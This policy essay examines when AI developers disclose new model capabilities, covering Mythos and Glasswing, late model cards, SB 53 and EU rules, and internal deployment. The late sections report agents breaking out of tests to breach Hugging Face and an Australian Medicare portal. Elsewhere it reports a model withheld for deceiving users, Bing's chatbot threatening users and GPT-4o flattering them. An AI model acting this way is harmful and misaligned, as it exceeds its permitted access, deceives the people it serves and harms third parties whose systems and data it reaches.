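Anthropic withheld the model and the details of vulnerabilities that nobody had yet fixed. For many of these vulnerabilities, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the written details. It is practically impossible to recover the details from the code, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had written them by April. This lets a developer prove later what it knew without telling attackers now, but until then readers have to take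 the seriousness of the flaws on trust.

On 2 June, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 initial partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It extended the project to about 150 more organisations. A week later it released two configurations of a new model (Anthropic, system card, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 was for trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5 was for everyone. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

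| Group | When they could first know about the model | When they could first use a model of this class |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | By 24 February | 24 February |
| Many of the first partners | Several weeks before 7 April | Several weeks before 7 April |
| Organisations added in June | 26 March, from the news | After 2 June, if they met Anthropic's conditions |
| Everyone else | 26 March, from the news | 9 June, with safeguards |

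The first partners had at least nine weeks to search their software before the general release, while the organisations added in June had a week at most. The June release was not a firm deadline, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop attackers from using its full abilities. But another developer could have released a similar model without such safeguards at any time.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes the programme as limited to a few major technology companies. The programme had more participants than that, but most software firms were left out.

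A small company that makes appointment software for dentists benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, and so do the dentists' patients, who don't need to know about Mythos. But if the appointment software itself had a flaw, the company could not initially use the new model to look for it, and patients' records would remain exposed. From 6 October, six months after the announcement, Anthropic let security professionals apply for access at three levels, so the company could by then have hired someone who qualified.

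Anthropic also chose the participants itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had suggested in 2021 that a neutral board should decide who gets early access. A board could include a wider range of users, and testers would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic launched Glasswing without such a board, but suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

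### Epoch AI's review of the hacking claims

Mythos Preview, like GPT-2, drew accusations of hype. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who found it suspicious that Anthropic was praising a model outsiders could not evaluate. At least one outside body, Britain's AI Security Institute, did test the model, and found it an improvement on earlier models, especially in simulated multi-step attacks.

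The research group Epoch AI then collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026. It treated finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploits, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

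The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners also had up to $100 million of free use, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no sign that it was better at finding vulnerabilities than the AI tools they had already used. Other users found that it raised fewer false alarms, which saves a lot of human checking.

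Epoch AI concluded that the claims were not just hype, although Anthropic's claim of a "leap" was well supported only for exploits. If older models were already good at finding flaws, the dental software company was not as badly off as it seemed. It could have started scanning its code in April with a model already on sale, and the public warning gave it a reason to.

The review also includes an example of premature scrutiny. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they relied on test results from an early version. Those results were accurate, but Anthropic had given its partners a much stronger version in April. An announcement in February might have led to the same mistake on a larger scale, unless Anthropic had said which version it tested and that the model was still changing.

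In September, OpenAI similarly announced that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would initially get access to the model's strongest capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that AI had made an important discovery: researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

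The government had issued notices about the discoveries three days earlier, without naming the companies. The notices were hard to interpret, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes. In its own notice, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint notice the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The two notices may be compatible, if the danger is serious but not close, but readers had no way to tell whether they were.

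Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two attacks that Mythos Preview had helped to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) names the targets as HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to check because experts must confirm that a formal proof proves the right statement.

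Nobody outside the companies and the governments they have informed can do either for the December findings. The difference is easy to justify, because naming a broken algorithm that protects real data would tell attackers where to look. But it also means people learned the least about the discovery most likely to affect them.

They could still prepare to some extent. The government and both companies urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the US standards for these methods do not have the same weaknesses. A hospital can start replacing its encryption without knowing which part is weak, but it cannot tell which systems to replace first. New encryption also does not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

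Bitcoin owners were in a worse position, because their transactions depend on elliptic-curve mathematics and the statement did not indicate whether that mathematics was affected. Traders may have been guessing too, since The Rupture Brief reports that the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain the same afternoon.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Because they are withholding the dates, the public cannot check this or work out how long the government had the information to itself. That matters because a government can use a weakness to read other people's messages as well as to protect its own. The companies could publish hashes of their dated reports now, as Anthropic did with its software vulnerabilities, and reveal the reports once most systems have moved to the new standards.

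### Telling the public when a capability first appears

Two proposals from 2024 would make such announcements depend less on the company's choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that September. But they agreed on four transparency measures, which they set out in October in FAI's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

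Under the first measure, when a leading developer first observes that a model has a major new capability, it should tell the public that the capability exists, but not how it was achieved. The developer's own safety plan would define what counts as major. The announcement could go through the government's AI Safety Institute, which could keep the developer's name secret. Kokotajlo and Ball worried that only AI companies, and perhaps a few senior officials, would know about the most powerful systems, which they considered incompatible with republican government.

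A disclosure rule triggered by a company's own safety policy might not have applied to Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited access because of the model's hacking ability, but its safety policy did not require it to. OpenAI's policy does have levels for hacking, and the company had classed a much earlier model as "high" in February 2026. Under such a rule, the same ability could require disclosure at one company but not at another.

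The second proposal deals with this by using a common scale. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that developers agree on "red lines", levels of risk that are unacceptable without adequate safeguards, and then identify the lesser abilities that come before each one. These precursors would fall into zones by how close they are to the line. For hacking, an outer zone might cover a model that finds simple flaws in small programs, and an inner zone one that writes working exploits for a web browser. The red line might be taking over a well-defended network unaided.

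The scheme then sets out who learns what:

1. The developer reports a precursor as soon as its internal tests reveal one, before deployment.
2. The report goes to a national AI safety institute.
3. The institute protects the information more strictly as the model gets closer to the red line, and can classify it if necessary.
4. Institutes in different countries share the information, provided the recipient can keep it secure.

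Pistillo and Stix deliberately left open what the public should hear. European law has a similar gap. They note that a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the AI Act's test for high-impact capabilities, but this notice does not go to the public.

Disclosure could come even earlier. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that companies announce a large training run before it begins, with its expected dates, computing power and capabilities. Schools, job centres and retraining providers could then prepare. Few other proposals are aimed at people who will never test a model or patch software. However, a forecast is less reliable than a test result. A job centre would also need to know roughly which jobs a model might change, and the developer may not know this.

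### Rivals

Companies might object that an early announcement helps their competitors, because a rival that learns a capability is possible can invest in it with more confidence, even without knowing the method. Replications of GPT-2 appeared within six months, but OpenAI had published a technical paper as well as announcing the capability. Kokotajlo and Ball would require companies to disclose much less.

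The December findings suggest that silence may not achieve much either, since two companies made similar discoveries independently within months of each other. When rivals are that close, an announcement probably speeds them up only a little. It could matter more to a developer that is further behind and deciding where to spend a limited budget.

Training plans are more sensitive. Belfield accepts that a competitor could change its own release date after seeing a rival's. He proposes weighing that risk against the public benefit for each item, and giving governments whatever is too sensitive to publish. Pistillo and Stix's scheme largely avoids the problem by keeping reports confidential, as long as the institutes do not leak them.

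### Attackers

An announcement's usefulness to attackers depends mostly on how detailed it is. Reading that a model can write browser exploits doesn't give an attacker the model or the exploits. The warning is more useful to defenders, who can install updates sooner and replace software that nobody maintains.

An announcement about cryptography reveals more, because it suggests where to look. According to the December statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and not in the post-quantum standards. That narrows the search for a capable foreign laboratory. The companies replied that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a good argument for telling defenders soon, but it does not show that the announcement was harmless. A short delay while the most exposed systems change over seems reasonable. Kokotajlo and Ball's rule does not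 explicitly allow for one. Pistillo and Stix's scheme is designed for such cases, but it leaves the public uninformed for as long as officials choose.

The two proposals could be combined. The safety institute would get a full report when a model entered each zone, and the public would get one sentence when it entered the innermost zone. Officials could delay that sentence for a fixed period if they gave a reason. The fixed limit is important because officials deciding when to discuss a dangerous capability would be at least as tempted to wait as the British benefits department, which wanted to withhold a list of its AI tools with no end date. The Information Commissioner ruled that delay unreasonable.

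### Advertising

When a company warns that its model is dangerously capable, it is also claiming that the model is very good. The incentive to exaggerate has grown since 2019, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios described them as trying to convince investors that business was strong while assuring governments that their models were safe.

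Outside checking limits what a company can gain by exaggerating. OpenAI's 2019 warning looked weaker once people could use the full model, and Epoch AI's review supported only part of Anthropic's claim. But both corrections took months, and a company may already have gained customers by then. A public notice would be more useful if an outside tester, such as the British institute, had confirmed the capability first. Confirmation might take a few weeks, unless the tester already had access.

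Anonymity would also reduce the advertising value. The American notice of 2 December was close to what Kokotajlo and Ball had in mind. Officials announced that American companies had made a discovery, without naming the companies or explaining the method, but the companies identified themselves three days later. Unless the rule forbade this, a developer could wait for the anonymous notice and then publicise its own part in the discovery, with the government's apparent endorsement.

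## GPT-4 in Bing and Gemini 2.5 Pro, documented after public access began

OpenAI and Anthropic announced GPT-2 and Mythos Preview before most people could use them. Microsoft and Google have each released a model to the public first and disclosed details about it later. Microsoft let people talk to GPT-4 in Bing for five weeks before it named the model, and Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public three weeks before it published a model card. Microsoft called its version a preview, and Google called its model "experimental".

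### Five weeks of GPT-4 in Bing

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft unveiled a new version of its search engine, Bing, that included a chatbot. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model more advanced than the one behind ChatGPT. Neowin (2023) reports that Microsoft would not identify the model further, except to mention its own "Prometheus" technology. People who wanted to try the chatbot joined a waiting list.

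OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March and published a technical report and a system card. The same day, Microsoft confirmed that anyone who had tried the new Bing in the past five weeks had already used an early version of GPT-4. Many people had assumed this, according to GeekWire. Two days later, the waiting list for the new Bing had shrunk to almost nothing (Morris, 2023, *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*).

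During those five weeks the chatbot quarrelled with users, threatened a few and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. On 17 February Microsoft limited people to five questions per conversation and 50 per day.

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and had been testing it since, so it could have published much of the system card in February 2023. An early card would have warned Bing's users that the model's output could be confident and false. It probably would not have prepared them for the threats, because it described OpenAI's own version of the model and Microsoft had customised the one in Bing.

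Some people had used the model even earlier. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote that year's transparency proposal, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied that the tests used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small trials that mixed in answers from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand.

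In November 2022, someone also complained on Microsoft's public support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney, which turned out to be the internal name of Bing's chatbot. It is unclear whether this chatbot was running GPT-4. The complaint described much the same behaviour that made headlines three months later, but hardly anyone noticed it because the public did not know Microsoft was testing anything.

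### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, first to developers and paying subscribers and within days to anyone with a free account. It advertised the model as its most capable yet but published no model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that an experimental release was a limited way to get feedback and improve a model before its full launch. Google published technical reports only for models that had passed the experimental stage, according to Gülen (2025) in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*.

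Critics pointed to three promises, which Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, set out:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models, including the results of safety tests.
- Under a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, it agreed to report its systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses publicly.
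- At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised public information about its risk assessments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.

The White House promise is the hardest to reconcile with what Google did, because it covered public releases and Gemini 2.5 Pro was plainly public. However, none of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote contains a deadline, so Google could argue that it published its report late without breaking its promise. Google called the accusation of reneging "inaccurate", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025).

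Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long, and one governance expert called it "meager". In this first version, Google promised a detailed technical report once the model was generally available and said that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". By 9 May, Google had replaced the second promise with a sentence saying that it might update its model cards with new evaluations.

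Google published the longer report in late June, the month it made the model generally available. Google had said it would publish then, but people had already been using the model for three months. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust". According to Fortune (2025), the company replied that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

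Google has since released a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the same day it opened the model as a preview, in November 2025. Delays matter more now because new models replace old ones so quickly. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash (Shao, 2026). A card for Gemini 3.7 Flash that came 22 days late would have described a model Google had already replaced.

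### When a public trial is still a prototype

Whether a model is still a prototype depends more usefully on who can join the trial, what they use the model for, and whether the trial has an end date than on whether the model might still change. A developer can change or withdraw a model on its own servers even years after its official release, so by that last test it would always be a prototype. Bing's waiting list made it a limited trial at first, but by mid-March nearly anyone could get in. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available to paying customers from the first day. Both were at least pilots, because people used them for real questions. Neither had the safeguards the EU requires for real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as a time limit and written consent.

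Developers have a good argument for public trials, which can reveal problems that laboratory testing misses. A week after launching its Bing chatbot, Microsoft said that the chatbot tended to go wrong in conversations of 15 or more questions, and that the company could not have found such problems in the laboratory alone. A few dozen testers working from a checklist may never argue with a chatbot for two hours, but some of a million users will. Developers may also change the model in response to users' reports, which would make a model card written on the first day wrong.

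But calling a model experimental doesn't reduce the risk to its users. If the model invents a court case and a user cites it in a letter to her landlord, the landlord, who never agreed to try the model, has to deal with the letter too. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair, because most chatbot conversations are much less dangerous than a flight, but Google had no need to leave the public uninformed.

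Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release, so it had results in March and could have published a two-page note with the version number, the tests so far and the known faults. This would not have stopped anyone from giving feedback, and might have improved it, since people who know which faults a developer has already found can look for others. Developers can also easily revise a card that becomes outdated, as Google did with its own after 23 days.

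### Laws that make release the deadline

In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed a legal requirement for large developers to publish a system card when they deploy a model and update it after any substantial revision. It argued that companies could otherwise stop publishing voluntary cards as their models became more powerful.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, set much the same deadline that September. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all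 this information meets the requirement.

New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines deployment the same way California's law does. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

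In the EU, the AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and companies can choose to sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's safety chapter covers the most capable models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as deployment | Making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software | The same | "Placing on the market": first supplying a model in the EU as part of a business, for payment or free |
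| Exception for testing | Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model | The same, and academic research at New York's accredited universities | Research, testing and development before that point, but not real-world testing |
| What is due | Public report, before or at deployment | The same | Report to the EU's AI Office by the time of release, with up to 15 working days more in some cases |
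| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |

The European report is much more detailed than the American ones, but it goes to officials. Companies that sign the Code publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that the AI Act requires little public disclosure from model developers. The European deadline also depends on release in Europe. GovAI notes that companies have sometimes launched models there later than elsewhere, or never. Americans may therefore use a model for weeks before its developer has to send the AI Office anything. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that all three sets of rules also provide for private reports on models that companies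 use internally.

The American exception for testing clearly covers a security firm that a developer hires to attack its model. How it applies to an "experimental" release is less clear, because the law does not specify whose purpose counts. Google wanted feedback on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its subscribers wanted answers to their questions. If only the developer's purpose counted, any company could postpone its report by asking users for comments, so a court would probably look at what people were doing with the model. New York's new AI office can write rules to implement the law and could settle the question for that state before January.

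Bing would have been a simpler case. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to Microsoft, which built it into a product, and this would count as deployment under SB 53 by 7 February at the latest, though the earlier trials in India might have fallen under the exception. But SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about a fifth of that. The required risk summaries would also have left out most of what went wrong, such as the chatbot insulting its users, because they cover only catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

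### Alleged breaches in 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), companies published fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework and requires the developer to follow it. The disputes in California have been about whether OpenAI followed its framework.

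In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards that its framework required at that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Outsiders therefore had no chance to dispute OpenAI's reading before the model was in use.

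The second complaint is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the new laws, and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier in four categories: hacking, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards contained the tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

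OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework, under which it rated Astra's hacking ability "critical". That framework has no category for loss of control. The Astra card therefore gave readers a good deal of information about hacking but no rating for loss of control, which was at least as topical after OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment in July. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

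The GPT-5.6 preview had a card, which is a sign of progress in one respect. In 2025 Google treated "experimental" status as a reason to delay publishing one, whereas the complaint against OpenAI was about what its cards left out.

In February, California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A duty that begins at release does little to address harm during testing. SB 53 did not cover the July break-in, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*,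 2026).

### What can still change on release day

Disclosure on release day comes too late to influence a model's training, but the developer can still rewrite the standing instructions, block certain requests, limit the length of conversations or return to an older version. Microsoft changed Bing within ten days of its release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it flattered them. Both changes followed reactions to the model itself rather than to a document about it.

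Even these changes become harder once people are used to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. A developer that discovers a fault in a popular model may face the same resistance.

SB 53 requires developers to provide a contact address, but not to hold a comment period or answer messages. It was not really designed to give the public influence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and so to ease what amounts to Collingridge's dilemma for lawmakers. Researchers and officials can use a release-day report for this purpose, though the deadline may also encourage developers to rush it.

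The best-documented cases of public influence come from consultations that laboratories ran separately from any release. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. Participants could propose principles and vote on each other's. About half of the resulting list overlapped with the principles Anthropic was already using. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's list and another on its own. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests.

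Anthropic stated in the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights as a result of this experiment. The public had about five months of influence before the release. The change was modest, but it was documented and made to a model that people went on to use.

OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge how its models should respond to difficult requests. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The answers mostly matched the Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some of the public's preferences and rejected others.

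In both consultations the laboratory asked the public how its models should behave, much as Amsterdam's officials took advice on the design of Smart Check. It did not ask whether or when to release a particular model. General principles are easier to consult on because people can discuss them without knowing anything about an unreleased product, and the answers remain useful when the model changes. For example, a teacher can explain how a chatbot should respond to a pupil who asks it to write an essay, but she would need to see the developer's test results to say much about whether the next model is safe to release.

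## Models used inside AI companies before release

A developer's staff usually start using a new model for real work weeks or months before customers can. This is called internal use, and the term also covers models that are never released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. The period has generally become shorter since then. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. But in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra at all because it tended to deceive users, as Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). A rule that requires a system card on release day would not cover such a model.

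Internal use can affect people outside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff often work with versions that lack the public model's safeguards, and that these versions may be able to run code on the company's servers or start training runs. A company can also use a model on its customers' data. Elon Musk has written that Grok, his company's model, will read every post and watch every video, over 100 million a day, to choose what each user sees. This affects users who have never opened Grok. Companies also use internal models to help build the next generation, so choices that outsiders cannot see shape the models the public will use later.

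### Two break-ins in the summer of 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, often with access to the internet. In July, agents running on unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Hugging Face announced the break-in, and five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI disclosed that four other public services were also affected, as Abdullahi reports in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).

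OpenAI then searched its records of past tests and training runs and found that an agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaches the portal | 0 |
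| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
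| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or other personal information. OpenAI's agents also breached systems at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department.

OpenAI did not know about the incident for more than half of the 96 days. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the latest of several that the company missed for months. A company cannot report something it has not noticed, so better monitoring would have saved more time than any disclosure deadline. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the agent and alerted staff urgently.

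OpenAI chose to wait for the next 29 days because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account, much as the British benefits department wanted to finish its records before naming its tools. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A three-line message in mid-August would have let Services Australia look for the weakness four weeks earlier. OpenAI also sent its only notice to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for a day and a half.

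The last 13 days are easier to defend. Services Australia had to check the report and secure the portal before the public, including any attackers, heard about the breach. The released messages show that government staff feared OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. But the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for nine days, which suggests that the government had no clear process for passing on such news. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

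OpenAI could not have warned Services Australia before June, because nobody expected the agent to go near Medicare. But it could have told the public that it was letting agents without the usual safeguards use the live internet. If it had, someone outside the company might well have suggested in the spring what OpenAI did after the break-ins, which was to block live access in its research environments and give agents stored copies of web pages instead.

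Anthropic has the same problem as OpenAI. In July, it revealed that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but it has not publicly named them, so those organisations' customers cannot tell from the announcement whether it concerns them.

### Why not wait for release?

Tying disclosure to release has other disadvantages, even if no agent ever escapes. A company about to launch a model is already in a hurry. If it must finish a report before the launch, managers will press staff to meet the deadline even if the report's quality suffers. Safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to help.

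If the most important risks arise mainly inside the company, the report also comes late for them. By release day, staff have probably used the model for weeks, and a thief could already have stolen its weights. A release deadline may also mislead people, including the company's own managers, into thinking a model is harmless until customers have it.

The alternative is to report on a schedule, such as every quarter. The report would also cover any unreleased model that was considerably more capable than the public ones and had been used internally for longer than a set period. To limit the burden on companies, the rule could apply only to models above a certain level of ability and let them withhold details for a few months, so they don't have to reveal upcoming products. A weaker version would give companies a month after each release to report.

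A quarterly deadline can also cause a rush, but missing it does not delay a product, so managers have less reason to cut corners. Users would still need system cards, because someone who starts using a chatbot in May needs to know its faults before a quarterly report comes out in July. The quarterly report covers what the company is doing with all its models, including those that outsiders cannot use.

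### Why not report at first internal use?

There are three practical objections to requiring the report when staff start using a model, though that seems the natural time if the risk begins then. The rush would be worse, because staff want a better model as soon as it exists. It is also hard to say when internal use begins, since a company may train a model continuously, try dozens of versions and give some of them to a handful of people. Companies would also strongly resist describing products they have not released, especially if their rivals did not have to.

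These are good reasons, but a schedule can also delay information about new models. If a company reports on 31 March and its staff start using a much better model on 1 April, they will have used it for three months before the next report. Until then, outsiders can judge the new model only by the evidence about the old one. This works if progress is gradual and the company's precautions have some margin, ideally enough for any model it might plausibly train in the next six months. A precaution that was barely adequate for the old model could fail with the new one.

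Progress may no longer be gradual enough for quarterly reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a company would have to report about every six weeks for each report to cover as much progress as a quarterly one used to.

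In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued against relying on release as the turning point. It accepted that testing before release makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can endanger people who are not customers if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues goals nobody intended. Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can stop its staff from using a model, but someone can steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

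METR also thought the public had a right to know what was coming, so that people could prepare or give their views. Its example was image generation. If people know a company has software that can produce convincing photographs of anything, they can be suspicious of photographs. But METR did not want companies to announce every capability at once. It compared disclosing capabilities to disclosing software flaws, which researchers often report privately first.

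METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. This is compatible with quarterly reports, because a company can test a model before its staff use it and publish the results later. The test can also be short. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to look for signs of misalignment before it made Mythos Preview widely available to staff, according to Charnock and colleagues. One day is enough to catch glaring problems but probably not much else.

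However, testing earlier would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. A review of tests and training runs also uncovered the Medicare breach. A rule that applied from the first day of internal use could therefore have missed both. METR had warned that a model might misbehave even during training. The incidents suggest that a company should tell outsiders how it contains its tests, as well as what the tests found.

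### Internal use in the three sets of rules

The California and New York laws that require public reports on release day also impose separate duties for internal use. The EU's Code of Practice addresses internal use less directly. Kwon and Casper compare the three, as do Delaney and colleagues.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General plan | How the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | A safety and security framework |
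| Regular report | Summary of risk assessments for internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" | The same | None on a fixed schedule, but the report due at release must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or test others |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
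| What the public sees | The plan, with redactions | The plan, with redactions | Usually a summary at most |

The American laws come close to the quarterly schedule, but the quarterly reports are confidential. They are also summaries, so the regulator does not automatically get the underlying test data. Neither law provides for independent checks of the reports. California partly makes up for this by protecting certain employees who report problems, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law.

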